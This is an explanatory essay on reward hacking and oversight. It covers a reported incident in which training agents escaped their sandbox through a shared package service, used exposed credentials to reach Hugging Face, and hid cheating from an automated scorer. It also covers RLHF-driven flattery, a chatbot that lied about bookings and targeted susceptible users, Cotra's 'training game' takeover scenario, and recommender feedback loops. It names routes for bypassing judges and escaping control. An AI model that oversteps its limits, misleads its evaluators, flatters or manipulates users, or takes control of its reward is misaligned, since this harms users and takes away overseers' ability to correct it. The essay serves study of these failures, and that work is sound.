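At least three things contributed to the attack: tasks that gave no credit for stopping, a shared service that let the agents reach other systems, and models that rarely gave up. Nobody has rerun the test with just one of these removed, so this explanation is an inference from what the agents did.

ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs cannot be exploited through the intended flaw, although they did not mean to include impossible tasks. Before the attack, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those tasks make up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. If OpenAI counted each task once, agents discussed at most about 15 of the other 700. Agents with tasks that models could solve evidently had little reason to use the board.

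Removing the impossible tasks, or giving credit for reporting them, would therefore probably have kept most of the agents out of the attack. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026) provides some evidence for this from programming. When coding agents had a way to report broken tests, reward hacking fell from 23.6 to 5.3 percent. At that lower rate, about 530 of 10,000 agents would still cheat. One agent started the main message board and one found the credentials, so a few persistent agents might have been enough. Better tasks alone would have made the attack much less likely, but still possible.

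It is also hard to keep impossible tasks out of training. On May 8, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using files stored online, but it had no internet access. OpenAI had not intended the task to be impossible. The agent kept looking for a solution and eventually tried to break into the package service to reach the files. Giving agents credit for stopping would help in such cases, but an agent could then game the score by reporting a hard task as impossible. The credit would have to be worth less than a real solution, and somebody would have to check at least some of the reports.

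Removing the shared package service is the single change most likely to have prevented the attack. On the night of July 9, one agent gained control of the machine running its sandbox, but OpenAI's network controls kept it off the internet. It reached the internet only by exploiting the package service. Without that service, the same models with the same impossible tasks would have had no obvious route to Hugging Face. They might still have cheated inside their sandboxes, which would have produced a misleading test score.

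OpenAI blocked the known weaknesses when it rebuilt the service, but agents were back on the internet by July 8. Separating the agents from one another would not have been enough either if they still had a way onto the internet. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even with a long time to work, but a smaller intrusion would still have been possible. In May, agents in an unrelated training run had already used other people's exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face.

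The third cause was the models themselves. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the message board. Some of the training had also rewarded agents for going beyond their limits. In one task, an agent had to make a social media post display a particular time, but its tools could not set the time. It took administrator control of the computer, changed the time and received the reward. OpenAI found that this kind of behaviour became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. This fits the view that what a system does with its access depends on its training.

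A model that gave up sooner would probably have caused a smaller attack, or none. But persistence also makes a model useful on hard tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol agents also joined the research model in the attack, and one reproduced a break-in that another agent had discovered. Newer models may need more restraint than older ones, since *CheatBench* (2026) found that they cheated more on matched tasks. OpenAI reports that surrounding a model with the instructions and software used in its public products can make it over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this test. If that holds up, developers may be able to restrain a persistent model without making it give up easily.

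### What the agents knew

Many of the agents noted that the attack was out of scope, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but they usually carried on. One reasoned that the task was impossible and that its peers were already carrying out the attack. A few agents refused to take part.

Agents sometimes abandoned a plan when another agent objected. One agent asked on the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get access), and the first agent dropped it. In Vaid's experiments, too, a warning in the team's chat reduced cheating, but a note in the shared record of earlier work did not.

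The investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it tried. Some of these agents decided that reporting was not their job, and others saw no way to do it. Giving agents credit for stopping would not have helped the second group unless they also had somewhere to send a report.

Agents often reasoned about deceiving the automated scorer but seldom about deceiving people. The investigators' searches could have missed cases, but this pattern suggests that most of the concealment was an attempt to pass the test rather than part of a plan to escape human control.

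### Penalties, hiding and credit for stopping

*When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) uses an economic model to examine when audits prevent this kind of conduct. In its model, rare, random audits can deter every type of agent if the evidence survives attempts to hide it, the agent cannot know in advance whether it will be audited, and the penalty can be larger than the loss of the task's reward. If agents can erase the evidence easily enough, no penalty will deter them all, and stricter auditing leads those that still cheat to hide it better. Developers then have to make hiding harder or cheating less worthwhile, for example by giving credit for stopping.

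Credit for stopping can deter cheating when penalties cannot. Suppose an agent gets 1 point for appearing to complete an impossible task, and 0 for stopping or being caught cheating. Even with a 90 percent chance of being caught, cheating earns 0.1 points on average, which is more than stopping earns. A 9-point penalty for being caught would lower that average to −8. But if the agent can erase all the evidence with effort equivalent to losing 0.8 points, cheating still gains it 0.2 points, however large the penalty is. A credit of 0.3 points for stopping would then make stopping the better choice.

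In July, the worst outcome the agents expected from the scorer was disqualification, which would only make them lose a reward they could not earn honestly. Those that considered themselves poisoned thought they had already lost it. Gans and Holden add that the agents could benefit from studying the scorer because it was fixed in advance.

OpenAI has since expanded its use of graders that reward an agent for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. It is also isolating its sandboxes more strictly and monitoring its models' written reasoning during tests. It says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

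Credit for stopping appeals to an agent's interest in its own score, but some agents in July were willing to sacrifice theirs. One still had a very large budget left when other agents urged it to end its run early for an experiment on the scorer. It hesitated, reasoned that its chances might already be close to zero, and agreed. Credit for stopping might have given it a reason to refuse, but would have less influence on an agent that cared more about helping the group than about its own result.

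## Chat models judged by the people they talk to

A person who judges a chat model's answers has to read them, so developers cannot isolate that person from the model's influence the way they can isolate a proof checker by running it in a separate process.

### How ratings become reward

Developers often turn people's opinions into reward through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A rater reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. From many such choices, developers train a reward model, a separate network that gives each answer a number. In the standard version, if answers A and B get the numbers r_A and r_B, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

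P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

With r_A = 2 and r_B = 1, the chance that the rater picks A is about 73 percent. If the rater picks B, training lowers r_A and raises r_B. The finished reward model can score answers that nobody has read, and reinforcement learning makes the chat model more likely to write answers that score well.

Users can rate a single answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, without comparing it to another. Developers can train a reward model to predict these ratings, or use the ratings directly to make approved answers more likely.

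*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) distinguishes three rewards. R* is what developers want, such as a correct answer. R_human is the rating a person gives in the time available. R_train is the number that training maximizes, which usually comes from a reward model. Because the reward model imitates human raters, it picks up their weaknesses. If raters tend to believe confident answers, confidence raises R_train whether or not the answer is correct.

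### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed the model's memory and used newer data.

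Each change had looked like an improvement on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (flattery and undue agreement). The updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's tests before the release generally looked good, but none specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but a small group of users seemed to like it, and OpenAI went ahead because of their response. The user trial counted thumbs-up ratings, among other things. A model trained to win those ratings should do well on such a test, so the trial partly repeated the new reward instead of checking it.

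OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which OpenAI published that week, attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also committed to blocking future releases over behaviour problems, even when user trials look good.

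The episode shows that users' approval can mislead a company about its own product. It is weaker evidence that the new ratings caused the flattery, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and neither account compares the model with a version trained without those ratings.

### Evaluators who accepted more wrong answers

Wen and colleagues had tested the effect of training models for human approval the year before. They used two small models with 7 billion parameters each. One answered two-option questions about long passages and argued for its choice, and the other wrote programs. They paid people to judge the models' answers to 250 questions per task, from before and after RLHF, without telling them which version had written each answer. For the passages, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer. For the programs, ten students who knew the programming language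 had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

The researchers tried two reward models for the questions. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests in a standard set, because evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
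|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot ratings | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After RLHF, the models were more convincing but barely more accurate. The question-answering model learned to invent more plausible evidence and to stop contradicting itself when it defended a wrong answer. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators relied on their own tests, which its faulty programs often passed. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF, so a lack of effort does not explain their mistakes.

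When Wen and colleagues trained the models on real correctness instead, accuracy improved and people accepted far fewer wrong answers than after training on the flawed rewards. Specifying the reward better therefore removed much of the problem. But the new reward came from an answer key or a full set of tests, so it also removed human judgement from the scoring, and the comparison can't show which of the two changes mattered. The same fix isn't available for advice or essays, which have no answer key.

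The models were small, and the programming result was barely statistically significant with only ten evaluators. More time might have helped the evaluators, though real users often spend less than three minutes on an answer.

### Manipulation aimed at a few users

Those evaluators took no part in the training, so the models could not learn about them as individuals, whereas a chatbot's users reveal a good deal about themselves. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when users rate their own conversations with a chatbot. They simulated the users with language models, because an experiment on real people would have been expensive and possibly unethical. In each round, a chatbot based on Llama-3-8B talked to the simulated users, and training made the replies they approved of more likely.

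The chatbot had ordinary safety training but learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. It encouraged users who wanted support for drug use or violence, and it agreed with extreme political views. When a booking tool failed, it claimed the booking had gone through or suggested the trip was a bad idea. When users were considering something harmful, it played down the risks. In the simulation, users who went ahead had a good time and rated its later replies more highly, an outcome Williams and colleagues admit is unrealistic.

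They then changed the users so that only 2 percent rewarded encouragement of their harmful habits, while the rest rewarded good advice. The chatbot learned to recognize the 2 percent from details about their character and encouraged harmful habits only in them.

Suppose 2 percent of users are susceptible. Ordinary users approve of good advice 90 percent of the time and of harmful encouragement 10 percent of the time, and susceptible users do the reverse. A model that gives everyone good advice gets 88.4 percent approval (0.98 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.1). One that encourages everyone gets 11.6 percent, and one that encourages only the susceptible users and gives the rest good advice gets 90 percent. Training can reinforce that 1.6-point gain over giving everyone good advice, but a company watching the average rating would see only a slight improvement.

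The obvious safeguards worked poorly. Mixing in general safety examples, up to three-quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harm, though it improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the data helped more in some settings. In the booking task, this stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot talked users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect. When only 2 percent of users were susceptible, standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference between the trained chatbot and the original model.

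The simulation shows that training can teach a model to identify users who reward harmful replies, even when such users are rare. It assumed that some users do this, so it doesn't measure how common they are.

### Flattery and persuasion in current models

Current models still give way to users who press them. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to play users who wanted agreement and kept pushing for it over five messages. Across 390 scenarios, the share of conversations in which a model was sycophantic ranged from 26.2 percent for Grok 4.6 to 64.4 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with GPT-6 Astra at 27.4 percent. Nearly all failures (94 percent) came after the first reply, so single-question tests would miss most of them. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary conversation, because the researchers designed the scenarios to provoke sycophancy and favoured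 those that one of the tested models had already failed.

An instruction to put accuracy first cut the rate to 3.1 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 7.4 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but it made all eight models worse at acknowledging what users were going through. On 110 scenarios designed to test this, Gemini's failure rate rose from 5.5 to 41.8 percent. A longer instruction asking for both accuracy and warmth prevented most of this decline in four models, though the researchers had written it to suit their own scoring rules. Pulipaka and colleagues say that no one has yet established a fix at the training stage.

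Human ratings may be a smaller cause of sycophancy than researchers once thought. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models after each stage of training. After the models learned from example answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92 percent as high as after the later training on preferences. Training on preferences raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. This is good evidence about small models trained on fixed sets of paired answers, but the study did not test a live thumbs-up signal like the one OpenAI added.

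Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found that raters in three large datasets preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Often the user was right, so the agreeable answer was the better one. The datasets differed when the user was wrong. For mistaken moral claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own questions, but −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which recruits raters in five countries to study a range of values. Changing who judges answers and how they judge them may therefore reduce the reward for flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that adding a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points across 14 models.

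Flattery does not always mislead people. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 participants make decisions about matters such as investments, forecasts and charitable giving. Their chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported what the participant was already inclined to do. Talking to it still moved participants away from their initial leanings on average, apparently because it also told them things they had not considered. A more flattering version had a smaller effect, and participants found it less useful and less enjoyable.

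The evidence on persuasion is also mixed. Conlon and Schwardmann describe a 2025 experiment by Cheng, Lee and colleagues in which a chatbot told to flatter people left them less willing to repair a quarrel than one told to do the opposite. Also in 2025, Rathje and colleagues found that standard models had no effect on attitudes to four divisive political issues, although deliberately flattering or challenging versions sometimes did. Chatbots can change people's minds when set up to do so, but this doesn't mean they are learning to do it to get better ratings.

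### Persuading a judge and changing a judge

Flattery reaches the rater in the model's answer, which is a permitted route, so we can't use the route to decide whether flattery counts as tampering. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as exploiting evaluators' quirks to look better without improving the answer. That description covers both gaming and fooling, and which one applies depends on what the rater is supposed to judge.

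If a thumbs-up means only that the user liked the answer, a user who gives one to flattery they enjoyed has rated it accurately, and the model is gaming the specification. But if the rater has to decide whether an answer is correct and believes an invented statistic, the model has fooled the rater. This happened to Wen and colleagues' evaluators, and to the simulated users who believed in bookings that didn't exist.

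Tampering requires a change in the rater's standards, which is a change to Θ in the notation R(S; Θ). Suppose a user rates an essay highly because a chatbot falsely said it had won a prize. The rating should fall once the user learns the truth. Now suppose another user has heard for months that criticism is unkind and starts giving honest criticism a thumbs-down. Correcting the facts about one essay would not help, because this user has no false belief about it. The changed standard would also distort every later rating this user gives, including ratings of other models.

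Developers could check for such changes by asking the same raters to score a fixed set of old answers every few months. If the scores drift, the raters' standards have changed. The drift would not prove tampering, since a good mathematics tutor also changes how students judge a proof. Developers can use an answer key to check whether raters have become better or worse judges of mathematics, but people may disagree about whether someone has become a better judge of kindness or good advice.

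Some of Williams and colleagues' results are close to tampering. The chatbot that talked users out of a trip changed what they wanted, so the failed booking no longer counted against it. The chatbot that played down risks changed what users did, and their experiences then raised its ratings. Neither result shows a lasting change in anyone's standards, and none of these experiments followed real people for months. Training that rewards one reply at a time also gives a model little incentive to change a user slowly, whereas a recommender system may serve the same user for years. Decoupled approval would offer little protection, because a user who has come to prefer flattery would rate it highest.

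### Can people correct the training?

Raters make mistakes even when their standards stay the same. Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures* (2022) argued that these mistakes could make training on human judgement dangerous. Cotra imagines a company training a model called Alex with human feedback on many kinds of task, until it can do scientific research by itself. By then, Alex understands how its training works and what its judges believe. Whenever the judges are wrong, Alex gets more reward for telling them what they believe than for telling the truth. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, Alex would have got more reward for concealing that the Earth goes round the Sun. Alex gets the most reward by always looking honest and deceiving people when they won't find out. Cotra calls this "playing the training game".

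Cotra accepts that white lies and flattery would not be a catastrophe by themselves, since employees and politicians use them too. The danger comes when the company puts many copies of Alex to work and people can no longer follow what they are doing. Alex could then get more reward by taking control of the reward than by pleasing its judges. Cotra concludes that a takeover is more likely than not if companies race to build the most powerful models they can, this kind of training is enough to produce them, and companies take only basic precautions. Cotra assumes racing and basic precautions to simplify the argument, and does not claim these assumptions are true.

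A common-sense reply is that people notice when a model deceives or flatters them, compare notes and correct the training. This happened with GPT-4o. OpenAI acted within days, and the software developer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) wrote that several journalists had contacted him about the story by April 30. Companies may also have less reason to increase flattery than critics fear. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants did not want more of it, and the researchers found no clear trend towards greater sycophancy when they tested 54 other models.

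In Cold Takes' *Appendices* to the essay, Cotra answers that punishing the deception people discover may teach a model only to avoid discovery. Suppose an honest answer earns 0.8, a successful lie earns 1, and a lie that people later discover earns −1. If the chance of discovery is q, lying earns 1 − 2q on average, which beats honesty when q is below 10 percent. A penalty of −9 lowers that threshold to 2 percent, but lies with a smaller chance of discovery still earn more on average than honesty. Better-informed judges would catch more lies, but a model could still exploit whatever the best available judges don't know. Using more varied judges has a similar limit, because some tactics, such as flattery, work on almost everyone.

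Faults are easiest to correct when many people can see them. GPT-4o flattered many users openly, so they could easily compare their experiences. If a chatbot misled only 2 percent of its users, the others would have nothing to report. Wen and colleagues add that developers who check a few answers by hand can also be misled. They tried to detect deception from their models' internal activity, but the method did little better than guessing.

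These failures of detection are not evidence that the models were playing the training game. The small models in the 2024 experiments did not need to understand their judges, because training reinforced whatever earned approval. In 2022, Cotra thought existing models lacked the creativity and self-knowledge to play it, but that is no longer safe to assume of newer models. Training has since made versions of o3 more inclined to follow what they believed their grader wanted, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents made plans to defeat a check they had only read about.

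Correction also depends on people keeping control of the training. The Cold Takes appendices list ways for a model to bypass its judges, such as editing the records they read, changing the code behind their rating buttons or bribing an employee. Cotra considers these methods more speculative than playing on people's biases, partly because people would punish them more severely if they found out. GPT-4o could influence users only through its replies, which could not stop OpenAI's engineers from restoring the earlier version. A model with access to the rating software might keep its high scores even after users noticed the problem and complained.

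## Recommender systems that change the data and tastes they are scored on

A recommender system is software that picks a viewer's next video or orders the posts in a feed, and it learns from what each user does. Netflix's recommender, for example, optimizes signals such as plays and thumbs-up ratings. According to *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), these signals stand in for the company's real aim, keeping members for the long term.

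Signals such as clicks are both the recommender's training data and its measure of success, and the recommender influences them whenever it ranks something. People can only click on what they see. If the system shows somebody a lot of cookery videos, it collects a lot of evidence about their interest in cookery and little about their other interests. The next version learns from those clicks, chooses videos accordingly, and is scored on the clicks that follow. The recommender can therefore alter its own evaluation without any plan to do so, even if all it can do is put items in order.

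### A campaign that retrained the algorithm

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) traces this loop on a large short-video platform. To reduce unhealthy late-night use, the platform gave extra weight between 1 and 5 a.m. to short videos of celebrities encouraging people to rest, but only for randomly chosen users. During the campaign week, those users' late-night use rose by 14.75 percent and their total use by 2.18 percent compared with other users. The increase in engagement lasted for weeks after the boost ended.

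Luo and colleagues think the recommender had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos. It had rarely shown them any, so it had little data on how they would respond. The campaign provided more data, and the recommender kept showing related videos afterwards.

On this reading, the campaign revealed tastes that people already had. But the recommender could have reacted the same way if the campaign had created a new taste, because the clicks would look the same. The platform's staff started this change, but ordinary rankings also feed into later training, usually with less new information.

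### When a prediction changes the outcome

Machine learning usually assumes that the distribution of the data, or how often each outcome occurs, is fixed. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) drops this assumption. It calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

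Here θ stands for a model's settings, and D(θ) is the distribution of data that results when people use that model. Retraining finds the settings that would have had the smallest average error on the previous model's data. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces gives back the same model.

Suppose a video service predicts that its users will watch an average of θ minutes of cookery videos a day, and shows them more of these videos when θ is higher. Users then watch an average of 10 + 0.5θ minutes. The first prediction is 10, based on data from before the service made any predictions. Once the service acts on it, users watch 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 15 minutes. Retraining raises the prediction to 15, which raises viewing to 17.5 minutes, and the next two rounds raise it to 18.75 and 19.375. The predictions approach 20, where 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20 and further retraining changes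 nothing. If the predictions didn't influence viewing, users would watch 10 minutes and the prediction would stay at 10.

At 20, the prediction is right on average, and a test on new data would confirm this. Yet the predictions themselves cause half of the viewing. They have changed the data, but this is not tampering, because each round of retraining only corrected the previous error and did not reward the model for increasing viewing.

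Perdomo and colleagues measure the strength of this influence with a number, ε. A system is ε-sensitive if changing the model's settings by some amount moves the distribution by at most ε times that amount. They measure the distribution's movement as the smallest average shift in outcomes that would turn the old distribution into the new one. In the example, raising θ by 1 adds half a minute to everyone's viewing, so ε is 0.5.

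They prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ / β

Here γ is a lower limit on how sharply the error curve bends around its minimum, and β is an upper limit on how quickly the slope of that curve changes when the model or the data change. For the squared error, (y − θ)², both are 2, so retraining converges when ε is below 1. Each round then multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most ε. In the example, that distance falls from 10 to 5 to 2.5.

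Influence therefore comes in degrees. If users watch 10 + εθ minutes, the stable prediction is 10/(1 − ε):

| Strength of influence, ε | Where retraining settles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 minutes |
| 0.1 | 11.1 minutes |
| 0.5 | 20 minutes |
| 0.8 | 50 minutes |
| 0.9 | 100 minutes |
| 1 | Nowhere: each round adds 10 minutes |

A recommender with little influence over its data behaves almost like one with no influence. Near the limit, a small increase in influence changes its behavior a lot.

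In some systems, retraining never settles on a stable prediction. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 1 if the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise, so retrained models alternate between predicting 1 and 0. A traffic forecast could alternate in the same way if drivers crowded onto whichever road it showed as clear.

A stable model may not have the smallest possible error, because some predictions make outcomes easier to predict. In a simplified version of another of their examples, a coin's chance of landing heads is 70 percent plus a tenth of the amount by which the predicted chance exceeds 50 percent. The stable prediction is about 72.2 percent, which matches the resulting chance of heads. A prediction of 75 percent would raise that chance only to 72.5 percent, so it would be slightly too high. But the average squared error would fall from 0.2006 to 0.2000,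 because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. An optimizer that took its own influence into account would therefore overstate the chance of heads.

Perdomo and colleagues show that, under some further conditions, the stable model is close to the one with the smallest error when influence is weak. When influence is stronger, the two can be far apart. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which retraining still converges, but to the model with the largest error.

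### When a learner begins to exploit its influence

Retraining in the cookery example does not account for how the next prediction will affect the next set of data. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied what could make a learner exploit such effects. They use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a change that a learner causes in its own data.

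"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" distinguishes between an incentive that exists and one that a learner responds to. A recommender could improve its accuracy by driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict. But if its training considers only the current click, it may never learn that its recommendations affect which users stay. The incentive is then hidden, but a change in the training method could lead the recommender to respond to it.

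In their simplest test, a learner predicts two numbers that vary randomly around zero, so the best honest prediction for each is 0. The researchers let the learner cheat by predicting above 0.5 for one number, which stops the other from varying on the next step. If the other number has a variance of 1, a prediction just over 0.5 raises the expected squared error by about 0.25 on the current step and lowers it by 1 on the next. With ordinary training, which responds only to the current error, the learner almost always learned the honest prediction.

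Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side. It periodically replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Learners that had made the next step easier were more likely to do well at selection, so their behavior spread, and large populations often ended up cheating in this way. This happened without any change to the measure of success, and it did not require any learner to understand what it was doing.

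The researchers got similar results with a game in which an agent plays against its own previous move. An agent that cooperates loses half a point now and gains a point on the next move, so one that maximizes only its immediate reward should never cooperate. Population-based training often produced cooperation. Q-learning without any outer selection also did so in three of five runs, although the researchers had set it to ignore future rewards. An agent that had just cooperated usually cooperated again, so the training wrongly credited its current move with the benefit of the previous one. Setting a learner to ignore future rewards may therefore not be enough to hide the incentive.

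A method called context swapping worked well in both tests. It moves learners between copies of the environment, so a learner that makes the next step easier benefits whichever learner arrives next.

It did not work well in a more realistic simulation of a news service. There, showing an article increased readers' interest in its topic, and readers who liked what they saw came back more often. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed the audience and its interests faster. When Krueger and colleagues compared recommenders with equal accuracy, population-based training caused extra change only above 60 percent accuracy, which suggests that weaker learners could not exploit their influence. The researchers programmed the simulated readers to be influenced by articles, so the experiment provides evidence only about how learners behave.

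A company that tries several versions of a recommender on its users for weeks and keeps the one that best holds their attention is running the same kind of selection process. It could choose a version that succeeds by changing its audience, even if no engineer intended this and each version was trained only on single clicks. Krueger and colleagues did not test a real company's process, but their results are a reason to check what such a process selects for.

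### Whose preferences should count

If a recommender can change what satisfies people, the company has to decide whether to judge it by their earlier preferences or their later ones. Rewarding users' real satisfaction instead of clicks, which omit much of what people value, would not settle that choice. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies the choice with a model in which a person's way of judging can change in response to what an AI system does. In the notation R(S; Θ), that way of judging is part of Θ.

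In one of their examples, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, but if the system shows him some anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. His original self would rate the first exposure at −100, and his changed self would rate each later one at +100. Suppose that leaving him alone earns 0. Influencing him also earns 0 over two steps (−100 + 100), but it earns 100 over three steps and 800 over ten. A system that maximizes total reward will therefore change Bob if it plans over at least three steps.

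Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning implicitly have this goal, because they add up clicks and each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. They compare eight possible goals and find faults in all of them. Five show the range of difficulties:

| Preferences that count | Effect in the examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist if the system plans far enough ahead | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
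| Those the person has at the end | The system changes Bob even when it plans only one step ahead | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Those the person has at the start | The system leaves Bob alone, but would keep him a conspiracy theorist if he already was one | Can prevent people from changing their minds |
| Those the person would have developed without the system | Bob keeps his original view | Gives up on helping people to develop better preferences |
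| Every set of preferences the person could have, all of which must favour the system over inaction | The system leaves Bob alone | May forbid the system from doing anything useful |

Sticking to a person's original preferences does not always protect them from influence either. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if being one would not make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition will encourage him to write. He becomes a poet and hates it, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because his earlier self would have approved.

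Changing how far ahead the system plans also has mixed effects. A short horizon can remove the reason to change Bob, but it favours clickbait, which gets a click today but loses the user's trust later. A longer horizon takes that loss into account, and Carroll and colleagues report that this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But it also leaves more time for a slow change in the user to raise the system's score.

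The mathematics does not determine which influence is acceptable. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can describe a change that most people would welcome. A student might dislike the first weeks of learning an instrument and later be glad that a teacher insisted. An exact specification would have to distinguish this student from Bob, although both dislike the influence beforehand and approve of it afterwards. Designers of this kind of optimizer therefore cannot finish writing the goal without deciding how the system may affect its judges.

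### What field experiments have found

These models show what could happen if feeds change people. Several large experiments have measured whether they do, mostly by looking at political attitudes.

The best evidence of a lasting change comes from an experiment on X that ran for about seven weeks in 2023, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 active users in the United States to X's algorithmic feed or to a chronological feed of the accounts they followed. Among some 1,200 people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic feed became more engaged with X, and their views on policy and current events moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. If views follow a bell curve, this shift would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the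 55th.

The algorithm had no detectable effect on which party people identified with or on affective polarization, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one. Switching it off had no detectable effect on any political attitudes.

One explanation for this asymmetry is that the algorithm had changed whom people followed. Users who switched it on were more likely to follow conservative activists. Even in chronological order, their feeds would have contained about 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Turning the algorithm off does not unfollow those accounts. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this helps explain an earlier study of Facebook and Instagram, in which replacing the algorithm with a chronological feed during the 2020 election had no detectable effect on attitudes. They also caution that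 people who choose a chronological feed may differ from other users in ways they could not measure.

Changing which posts an algorithm favours can affect polarization within days. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to rearrange the feeds of 1,256 X users for a week. Showing people fewer posts that expressed undemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party warmed their feelings towards that party by 2.11 points on a 100-point scale, while showing them more cooled their feelings by 2.48 points. Neither change had a significant effect on engagement.

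In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a longer test with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X. For up to six months around the 2024 election, they tried five alternative rankings, with aims such as promoting constructive posts or adding reliable news. Together, the rankings reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties by about 1.5 points out of 100. They had no significant effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

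Short exposure to slanted recommendations may change what people watch but not their political attitudes. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 8,883 people on a site that imitated YouTube. In three of them, some participants mostly got recommendations that shared the political slant of the video they had just watched, while others got an even mixture. The recommendations changed which videos people chose and how long they stayed, but had no detectable polarizing effect on their attitudes. Sessions lasted only 15 to 30 minutes, and Liu and colleagues do not rule out effects from longer exposure or on a small, susceptible group.

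### How reassuring the small effects are

A sceptic can reasonably reply that feeds barely change people. The averages from these experiments give no sign that rankings turned anyone into an extremist, and party loyalty did not change. Small effects also don't always build up. In the cookery example, an influence of 0.1 raises viewing by only 11 percent, however many times the service retrains its model.

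The experiments could understate a feed's effect on a whole society. Stray and colleagues could change only what participants saw on desktop computers, while most people use social media on phones. They also could not measure how less hostile users might affect their friends, or how writers and politicians would adapt if a platform changed its ranking for everyone. They expect the real effect to be larger for all these reasons. In experiments that switch an algorithm off, participants have often been using it for years, so finding no effect from switching it off may mean only that the algorithm's earlier effects have lasted.

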